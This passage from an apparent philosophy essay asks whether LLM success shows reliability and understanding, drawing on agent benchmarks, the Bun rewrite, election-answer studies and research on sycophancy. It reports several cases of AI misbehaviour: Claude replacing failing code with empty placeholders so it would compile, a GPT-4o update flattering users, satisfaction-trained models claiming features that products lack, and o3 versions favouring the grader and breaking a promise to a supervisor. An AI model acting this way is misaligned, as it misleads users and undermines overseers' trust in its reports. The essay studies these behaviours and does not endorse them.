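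The results for confidence were mixed. Recent models, and Claude models in particular, were better *calibrated*, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But calibration doesn't guarantee that an agent can tell which tasks it will fail. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but a company can't use that confidence to decide which tasks to send to a clerk. The ability to separate successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench, but it didn't improve noticeably on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models.

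Recent models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare.

These findings are a good reason not to infer reliability from accuracy, but they don't give a general error rate for agents. Twenty-six airline tasks are a small sample, and the researchers tried only one way of connecting the models to tools on each benchmark. GPT-4o, an older model, judged the safety violations and could have made mistakes. Developers have released stronger models since May 2026.

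Flaws in a benchmark can also make an agent look unreliable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and is confident in its answer will look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on the 26 sound airline tasks with their results on the full set of 50, and nearly all the agents looked more predictable on the sound ones.

They also argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when it works alone. One that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

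### Rewriting Bun

A large software project from 2026 shows how much good checks can achieve. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, with about 64 copies working at once at peak. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

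When the model finished its first draft, none of the code worked. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the model corrected. Sumner then used Bun's existing tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks on Linux alone. The tests were in a different language from Bun's own code, so they worked for both versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new code only after it had passed every test on six combinations of operating system and processor, and he had made sure that the tests were really running.

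Other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They received only the new code, without the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. This helped keep the writer's excuses from persuading them, but the writer and reviewers could still share blind spots from their training. The compiler and the tests were more independent checks because they weren't language models.

A model can also pass a check without doing the job properly. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

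Despite these checks, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults. Most came from code that was "syntactically identical in both languages but semantically different". For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Rust removes the similar-looking line, along with any code inside it, from the version that users receive. One such line also did necessary work, so a feature worked for Bun's developers but failed for some users. The model had copied the wording without making the semantic distinction between the two languages.

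Sumner's team fixed all 19. Such mistakes could also do only limited harm, because accepting the code did not mean releasing it, and users could stay on the last Zig version in the meantime. Anthropic began using the new Bun in its coding tool, Claude Code, in June 2026. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. According to Sumner, the tool started 10% faster on Linux and hardly anyone noticed any other difference.

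Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and has an interest in the project's success, and there may be faults that nobody has found yet. But whatever the exact number, the model made thousands of mistakes on the way to a working program, and almost none reached users. This task was unusually easy to check because the old program defined the right behaviour and its developers had spent years writing tests for it.

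### Telling people how to vote

In the weeks before the November 2026 US midterms, people asked chatbots when and how to vote. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports a test of seven AI services that used questions Google suggests as people type. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting arrangements contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

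The same answers can be reliable enough for one voter to act on but not for another who cares more about voting. Suppose a misleading answer harms a voter ten times as much as a good answer helps her. She should then act on an answer if the chance that it won't mislead her is above 10/11, or 91%. About 94% of the answers weren't misleading, so she should act on an average one. For a voter to whom losing her vote matters twice as much, the threshold is 20/21, or 95%, so she shouldn't.

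A voter could check an answer on her election office's website in a minute or two, but she can also act on it without checking. A faulty program may crash or fail a test, whereas "Polls close at 8 p.m." looks the same whether it is true or false. She may find out it was false only when she arrives after the polls have closed, too late to vote in that election.

Error rates also vary with the question and with how researchers count errors. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September on a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 voter guides written by leading chatbots, in which basic information was wrong at rates as high as 48%. A voter guide contains many facts, so it has more chances to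 be wrong than an answer about one deadline.

The threshold is based on the assumption that not acting is worth zero, but a voter who gets no answer may be worse off than one who gets an imperfect answer. In the test by Innovating for the Public Good, 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal can't give a voter the wrong date, but she might miss the date because she was never told it.

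The political scientist Yamil Velez makes a similar point about choosing candidates. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that we should consider the alternative, since most voters won't spend hours researching the options at a county office. That is a fair defence of using a chatbot to learn about an obscure local race, but a weaker one of relying on it for the date of an election, because voters can easily find the official date.

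Companies can build some of the checking into their products. Anthropic tested two of its models with more than 600 prompts about the midterms and found that they searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Searching makes an outdated answer less likely, though a model can still find an old page or misread a new one. When a chatbot can search, its test results depend on the search as well as the model.

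This may matter when comparing services. Innovating for the Public Good found that Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Claude models therefore produced both a working version of Bun and a high rate of wrong answers about voting. Averaging the two into a verdict on Claude's reliability would be a mistake, because whether a model is reliable enough also depends on the task, its checks and its stakes. A far higher share of Claude's code than of its voting answers may have been wrong at first, but a compiler and a million tests checked the code before it reached users.

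A company has to keep asking whether its model is reliable enough, even if the model never changes, because the consequences of a mistake can change. If the streaming service removed its undo button to save money, a model that is right 90% of the time would no longer be reliable enough to close accounts, even though it made no more mistakes than before. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never makes a mistake would be reliable enough for anything, but they point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks.

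## Whether success in use shows understanding

The manager of the streaming service can know that her model is reliable enough to close accounts without knowing why it is reliable. According to the evidential claim, its success is a sign that it understands what customers write. This is an inference to the best explanation, like diagnosing measles from a rash. The rash supports measles only if measles explains it better than an allergy would. Similarly, to judge whether the model's success supports understanding, we need to know what else could explain that success.

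### Four explanations of a good record

Suppose the model handles ten thousand conversations well. It might understand the requests, which here means that it responds to what they mean and can apply the same distinctions to unfamiliar cases. It might have memorised the usual requests and the right responses to them. It might rely on shallow cues, which are surface features, such as the word "cancel", that usually go with the right answer. Or it might make many mistakes that a clerk or a program corrects before customers notice.

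How much a success tells us depends on how likely it was under each explanation. If U is the hypothesis that the model understands, R is a rival hypothesis and E is the evidence, then

P(U | E) / P(R | E) = [P(U) / P(R)] × [P(E | U) / P(E | R)]

A model that understands and a model that has memorised the usual requests would both handle "cancel my subscription" correctly. The last fraction is then close to 1, and ten thousand such requests hardly change the odds. But suppose a customer writes, "I'm moving in with my sister and she already has an account." If a model that understands has an 80% chance of asking whether he wants to cancel, and the other model has a 10% chance, then asking once multiplies the odds of understanding by eight.

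The four explanations differ most in the failures they lead us to expect:

| Explanation | Where the model should succeed | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | New cases and related tasks, even when the usual cues are misleading | Mainly where something else gets in the way, such as a very long message |
| Memorised answers | Questions that appeared in its training data | New questions, including easy ones |
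| Shallow cues | New questions with the usual cues | Cases where the cue points to the wrong answer |
| Outside checks | Tasks where something catches the errors | The same tasks without the checks |

A success can have more than one correct explanation. When Claude rewrote Bun, for example, the compiler and tests caught thousands of errors, but Claude still had to write the code.

### Lookup tables and clever horses

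In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and gives the next line. It could talk as well as any person, but it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that sensible conversation isn't enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces its replies.

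Nobody could build a machine that stores every sensible sequence of words and looks up its answers. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, possible sequences of 50 words. Even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, the machine would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Millière and Buckner point out that LLMs memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they also write text that appears nowhere in their training data. So lookup may explain some of a model's answers, but not all of them.

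Shallow cues are harder to rule out than memorisation. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was reacting to small movements people made as the taps reached the right number. Hans had not memorised the sums and could "solve" new ones as long as the cue was there.

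Psychologists and linguists distinguish *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion, from *competence*, the underlying ability. Hans, like a pupil who copies the answer to 17 × 24, performed well without being able to do the arithmetic. A tired accountant may get the answer wrong despite being able to multiply. Likewise, a model's mistakes don't always show that it lacks an ability.

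Better experiments can help to separate success from understanding. For example, Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which every subject stood next to its verb. The models still chose the right verb form in new sentences where many words came between subject and verb. A model that had only learned to match neighbouring words would have failed, so this is good evidence of competence, at least in grammar.

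### Taking everyday descriptions at face value

People who use chatbots say that they answer questions, misread them or know things. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that we should start from such observations, just as we do with other people. Their argument has three steps:

1. We observe that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them.
2. Abilities like these belong to a network of mental abilities. Answering a question, for instance, involves having beliefs and trying to do something.
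3. So ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions, and is a complete cognitive agent.

They deny that "ChatGPT understood my question" is merely loose talk. Someone who says it is three o'clock at two minutes past three will usually take it back if pressed, but many people would not take back the claim about ChatGPT. They also deny that people who say this are only pretending.

Much of the book responds to sceptics. Those who say that an LLM is "just autocomplete" commit what Cappelen and Dever call the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is *just* a basketball player. The closely related redescription fallacy is to treat a model's training objective as a full description of what the model does.

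A sceptic could add that token prediction explains everything an LLM does. Cappelen and Dever reply with a dilemma. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that LLMs understand. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. But the sceptic can avoid both options by describing the outputs neutrally, as strings of words, and asking whether we need to mention understanding to explain them.

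This also makes the first step less secure than it looks. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. According to Stone and Stojnić, Weizenbaum reported that people felt they were talking with a sympathetic listener. These people may not have been speaking loosely or pretending, but they were wrong. When we sincerely describe a system as understanding, we express a belief, and we still need to find out whether it is true.

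Cappelen and Dever can reply that an observation may be good evidence even if further evidence could overturn it. Once we see the few rules ELIZA used, we no longer think it understood anyone, but seeing how an LLM works doesn't settle the matter in the same way. This is a good reply, but it makes the first step of their argument depend on ruling out rival explanations. Sceptics can also run the argument in reverse and say that if understanding requires intentions, and chatbots have none, then ChatGPT doesn't understand questions.

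### Does meaning explain what the model does?

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, takes up the sceptic's third option. Under the Functioning Criterion she proposes, a system has understanding only if its states have content and the relations between their contents help to explain, causally, why it behaves as it does. For example, if the service's model understands "end my plan", it closes the account partly because one of its states is about wanting to leave, and someone who wants to leave is asking for their account to be closed.

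Titus's rival explanation is that a model responds only to statistics about which words occur together. Because people use words meaningfully, these statistics closely match the relations between meanings. A model could therefore produce sensible text without its behaviour depending on meaning.

Her best example concerns a puzzle about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. People tend to judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sudeep Bhatia gave the puzzle to older programs that represent each word as a single vector. He averaged the vectors for the description, and the result was closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller", so the programs made the same mistake as people. But they could do this without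 any idea of what a feminist is, because words like those in the description often appear near "feminist".

Some people reply that sensitivity to meaning is just sensitivity to such statistics. Titus answers that this misdescribes our own understanding. When we judge whether Linda is a typical feminist, we are thinking about people, not about which words go together.

Titus's criterion explains understanding by states that already have content, which would make it circular if only systems that understand could have such states. But according to teleosemantics, for example, a state can have content even in a system that understands nothing. Titus also offers the criterion as a necessary condition, not a definition, so she can leave it to other theories to explain where content comes from.

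The more serious problem is that "statistics" can cover almost anything. Titus suggests that GPT-3 could summarise an article by using cues such as "I will argue that", repeated terms, and the first sentence of each paragraph. Researchers could easily test this by writing articles in which these cues point to the wrong conclusion and checking whether the summaries are still right. If they are, the sceptic might suggest a subtler pattern, and then another. A sceptic has to name the statistics in advance, because if every regularity that a model could learn from text counts as a statistic, no test could refute the statistical explanation, and it is no longer an alternative to understanding.

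Titus accepts that interventions on a model's internal states could help show whether it understands language, but only if an account based on meaning explains the results better than one based on word statistics. For the service's model, researchers could compare a state for "wants to leave" with a state for "used a word that often appears near *cancel*", and test both on a customer's message, "Whatever you do, don't cancel." Interventions on Othello-GPT's internal board come close to this kind of test, though only for a game.

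Titus treated the statistical explanation as the default because she thought it was simpler. That was reasonable for the programs that Bhatia tested, and perhaps for GPT-3. As support, Titus cited ChatGPT's poor summary of part of her own paper, which replaced her term "Statistics-of-Occurrence Models" with "Statistical Outcome Models". But if a bad summary is evidence for the statistical explanation, a good one should be evidence against it. As models succeed at harder tasks, the cues they would need become more complicated, and the explanation loses the simplicity that favored it.

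### Potemkin understanding

A few exam questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poem wrong. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models may misunderstand concepts in other ways, in which case exams designed for people are poor tests of what models understand.

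They express this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to correct uses of the concept and 0 to incorrect ones, and f\* is the right interpretation. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if any interpretation a person might have that agrees with f\* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has "Potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if

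f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

So it passes the test that would show understanding in a person, but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

The researchers used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as the keystone and asked seven models to define each concept. The models did so correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, it then had to apply them in three kinds of task:

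| Task | Share wrong overall | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | about 27% | about 24% | 33% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report the first result as 0.55 because they double the error rate so that guessing would score 1. A score of 0.55 doesn't mean the models were wrong more than half the time.

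These results suggest that the models had partly memorised the definitions, which appear in many textbooks, whereas the examples were often new. But the models did much better than chance at recognising examples, so they had learned more than the definitions. The question is whether their mistakes show that they misunderstood the concepts.

The study has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues use examples to argue that no one who understood the concepts would make such mistakes, and some of the mistakes are odd. But plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet and would struggle to write one, and two readers who agree on what a sunk cost fallacy is may disagree about whether a Reddit post commits it. Rhymes and syllables may also be especially hard for models, which process tokens rather than sounds. Mistakes with them could reflect a limit on performance rather than understanding,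 like a deaf poet's difficulty with rhyme.

Defining a concept may be too easy a test of understanding. The researchers also tried requiring several correct classifications, which helped only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered all ten further questions correctly, and even a model that is right 90% of the time would usually get at least one wrong if its mistakes were independent.

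In another test, the researchers asked a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which of the two it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. In one case it explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, produced words that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues see this as a sign of incoherent concepts. But a model that can recognise its own bad rhyme has at least some grasp of rhyme, and its difficulty may be in planning a line that ends on the right word.

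A third test started with exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote and answered related questions, then graded its own answers, including some it had deliberately made slightly wrong. About 31% of its grades differed from what they should have been. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model can also fail to notice its mistakes. But this bound assumes that every mistake is a misunderstanding, and some may be slips.

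The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. It also shows no simple trend. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons step by step, contradicted itself only about 1.5% of the time in the second test, but about 33% of its grades in the third test were wrong.

Cappelen and Dever warn against the "Performance–Existence fallacy", which is inferring from bad performance that something has no mind. They imagine aliens who conclude that people have no minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago. The warning is fair, but Mancoridis and colleagues don't rely on bad performance alone. They argue that a good answer from a model may be weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a person. That can be true even if models understand a great deal.

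### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics offers much stronger evidence against memorisation. In early August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, writes that he hadn't necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its model had shown that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a smooth force can make a fluid initially at rest reach infinite speed in a finite time.

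The models couldn't have looked up these solutions, because nobody had found them, but they could draw on everything people had written about related problems. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, considers this a key ingredient, since no human mathematician can absorb all past work. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, argues that mathematicians should take communal pride in any new idea a model produces. Drawing on past work affects who deserves credit, but it doesn't show that the models lack understanding, because human mathematicians also build on ideas they learned from others.

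Gowers noticed that models had solved nearly all the most famous problems by finding counterexamples, which might suggest that they generate many candidates and keep one that works. But it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond a certain point is the sum of three primes. We could say he found an example of such a point, but nobody would call his theorem a counterexample. Some counterexamples also take a difficult proof to establish. One of OpenAI's ten results was the first "non-sofic" group, and showing that a group is non-sofic requires proving that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it in a certain way. Gowers adds that models can find proofs of difficult statements too.

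### What a proof checker contributes

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check whether each step follows from the rules. Goldberg reports that a model can now solve some hard problems from a single prompt, including some that Goldberg had tried and failed to solve. The prompt tells the model to keep trying and to produce a Lean certificate along with its paper.

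If the certificate is valid, the theorem is true as stated in Lean. A person still has to check that the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem, but nobody needs to trust the model. This is about the strongest support the practical claim could have. It supports the evidential claim less, because Lean would accept the same proof whether it came from a mathematician, an LLM or random typing.

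Perhaps the model makes a huge number of attempts and the checker throws out the bad ones. A single prompt can lead to many attempts. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), in *陶哲轩、邓煜等菲尔兹奖得主“开炮”*, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and 88 hours in the search for the Navier–Stokes result.

But filtering explains only why we don't see the bad proofs, not why there was a good one among them. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and at each step there are ten valid moves, of which one leads towards the theorem. A random search would find the proof once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. If each of 10,000 agents tried a billion proofs a second for 88 hours, they would make only about 3 × 10¹⁸ attempts. Checking each step as they went wouldn't solve this, because Lean can check whether a move is valid but not whether it is promising.

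Most theorems have more than one proof, so the real odds are better than this. Even so, the model must choose promising moves far more often than chance would, on problems nobody has solved. That requires sensitivity to how mathematical ideas are related, which is a large part of what we mean when we say a mathematician understands a subject.

Chess programs also choose promising moves, and few people think they understand much. But a model that proves theorems works in many more areas than a chess program, and can often state its ideas in English as well as in Lean. This would be hard to explain if the model had no understanding of mathematics at all. Its success at proofs does not show that it understands other subjects, however. Proofs depend on logical relations between statements, which Lean can reduce to rules about symbols, so a model could be excellent at them without grasping what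 a summer camp is or why a customer wants to leave.

### Whose understanding?

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that may seem to contradict this. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the text. The signatories accept that models can solve major problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

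They are mainly concerned with *human* understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and teach. If models produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, we may have the solutions without the ideas. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Akshay Venkatesh similarly worries that mathematicians may lose direct experience of understanding. This could happen even if the models understood their proofs perfectly, and people might still learn a great deal by studying what the models produced even if the models understood nothing.

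The declaration's critics also mostly discuss people. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, points out that some mathematicians seek understanding to solve problems, while others solve problems to understand. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. Nguyen doesn't extend this point to models, but if a person can understand a proof without understanding everything it relies on, we shouldn't demand complete understanding from a model.

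Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, finds language models much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs may be correct and contain important new ideas, but are often messy, badly motivated and full of needless calculation. We might expect such proofs from a long search that happened to succeed. But people who understand something can also explain it badly. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki, whose claimed proof of the ABC conjecture other mathematicians have not been able to follow. Cohn supposes, for the sake of argument, that Mochizuki has thought through a valid proof.

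A better test would be what a model can do with an idea once it has found it. Gowers recalls that at about the age of 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began writing out the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 and 6. He discovered that taking differences n times, starting with nth powers, always gives n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). When he later learned about polynomials, he understood them better because he had already played with these sequences.

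A pupil who had only memorised this rule could say that cubes lead to 6, but one who understood why it holds could also work out that n³ + n leads to 6 and 2n³ leads to 12. Researchers could similarly ask a model that has just proved a new theorem which step of the proof fails without a given assumption, or where else the main idea would work. They would allow it only one attempt, with no checker. Good answers would be hard to explain by search and filtering. If the model could answer only by starting another search with thousands of agents, the checker would deserve more of the credit for the original proof.

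## Whether training and users reward truth or approval

A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but most of what people ask chatbots has no such checker, and much of post-training rewards whatever looks right to raters. This is a problem for every account that ties content to selection or usefulness. If training keeps an internal state because raters liked the answers it led to, the state's function may be to track what pleases people rather than what is true. Success semantics has the same problem, since a model that aims at approval succeeds whenever people approve. Satisfied users are also weaker evidence of understanding if developers trained the model to satisfy them.

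### A date that the rater can't check

Suppose the streaming service trains its model on people's ratings. Customers ask when their plans end, and the model can read their account records, but some records have no end date. Raters usually see only the conversation. They give 1 point to a definite date and 0.4 points to "I can't find an end date on your account", which seems less helpful. For a share c of the answers, they also check the record and give a made-up date 0 points.

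If we ignore lucky guesses, a made-up date earns 1 − c points on average. When the record has no date, training therefore favours making one up unless raters check more than 60% of the answers. When the record does have a date, copying it earns 1 point, so training favours copying even if raters check only a few answers.

Suppose raters check one answer in ten. Training then strengthens a state that carries the date from the record into the answer, because that date is correct. Teleosemantics can count this state as about the end of the customer's plan. Training also strengthens a second state, which appears whenever someone asks for a date and makes the model more likely to give one. This state persists because people like definite answers, so if it is about anything, it is about what the customer would like to hear. When it leads the model to invent "1 March", the sentence is false in English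 and the customer may lose her television, but the state has not misrepresented anything, because it did what training selected it to do.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) treats truth as a standard of correctness for states that fine-tuning selects because they contribute to truthfulness. The second state isn't selected for that reason, so the argument doesn't cover it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves a related result, that the rate at which an idealised learner does a task in a given situation converges to how often people reward the task there, so truth can affect what the learner does only by affecting what people reward.

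### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update of GPT-4o, the model whose warmth many users later missed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release began.

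The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment did not come from an experiment that tested each change separately, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

Users' approval helped to select the states inside the model, and it also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and followed the users' judgement.

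In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but people can also stay satisfied with false claims, as some do with horoscopes all their lives. We also learn little from the episode about what the model's states tracked, since a model may praise an essay even when its states represent the essay as bad.

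### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the term to LLMs. They distinguished "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which involves only indifference to truth.

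Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure this indifference. They used an imaginary shop in which an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer wants a certain feature but can see only the prices. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product: that it had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. They then compared small Llama models before and after training on immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

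| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was there, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Evaluators gave more than 80% of the trained model's responses the top rating for satisfaction. Customers were happier with the model after training, but it also described nonexistent features to far more of them.

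Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the products, and treated the probability p that a model gave to a statement as its belief. If y is 1 when the model claims that the statement is true and 0 when it claims that it is false, their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. A model that claims just what it finds probable scores close to 0, and so does a consistent liar, whose claims depend on its beliefs in reverse. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1. Training raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it".

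The index relies on multiple-choice answers to reveal the beliefs at work in ordinary conversation, and they may not. But the results in the table are striking even without the index. They are also evidence against a blanket claim that models are indifferent to truth. Before this training, the model usually reported correctly that a feature was missing or expressed uncertainty. Even afterwards, it was less likely to claim a feature when its information showed that the product lacked it. Indifference seems to come in degrees, and training can increase it. Commercial developers also reward correct answers, so we shouldn't expect their models to change as much as these did.

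Checking whether each sentence was true would not have solved the problem, because after training the models did more *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering also became more harmful. It was associated with a fall in the value of customers' decisions of 0.49 on the researchers' scale before training and 0.89 after, and it overtook unsupported claims as the most damaging tactic.

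### Siding with the grader

The shop assistant may have learned only to say yes. A more capable model could learn what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers want.

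The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated what the grader rewards from what users want by changing what models believed about each. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If both copies write in whichever style they think the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of users'. The documents covered both preferences because a model taught only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing.

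They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models hadn't simply become more deferential to authority.

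Another test concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the invented documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leaders. The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so anyone who tested it only under that condition would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

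Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. Their evidence about o3 comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks, so it doesn't establish how common reward-seeking is in released models.

Reward-seeking doesn't show that a model's states lack content. A model that changes its behaviour based on what it believes about its grader seems to have a state about the grader. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a case in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered "4". Its state may have tracked the grader's preference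 quite accurately, but that didn't help the user, who wanted an odd number.

### Rewards that depend on the world

Defenders of the selection argument can reply that developers no longer depend only on raters. Developers also reward models when their code passes its tests, their proofs pass a checker or they use a tool to close the right account in a database. These rewards don't depend on whether anyone likes the answer, so training should favour states that track whether it is right.

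Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that such a reward can still produce sycophancy. They trained a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. In some runs, each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. It did not do this when the training hints were right 25% of the time or less, or when there were no hints in training.

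The explanation is that training strengthens whatever accompanies rewarded answers, including things that nobody intended to reward. Soubki and colleagues describe this with an equation that George Price developed for evolution. For a trait that we can measure in the answers themselves, the change in its average level after a training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. If training multiplies the probability of each agreeing answer by 1.2 and the probability of every other answer by 0.8, the covariance is 0.1, and the share of answers that agree rises from 50% to 60%. The increase is the same whether or not agreement itself earned the reward.

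The equation leaves out a distinction that teleosemantics needs, since the theory requires training to keep a state *because* of the information it carries. When Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes for tameness, they also developed floppy ears, but the ears played no part in making them tame. Some sycophancy could be a similar by-product of training. The arithmetic model is different because a hint that is right 90% of the time is good evidence of the answer. The model's state may have had the function of indicating the correct option, and a wrong hint may have fooled it as a bee fools a frog. So a model that agrees with us may be using what we say as evidence of the truth, rather than tracking our approval.

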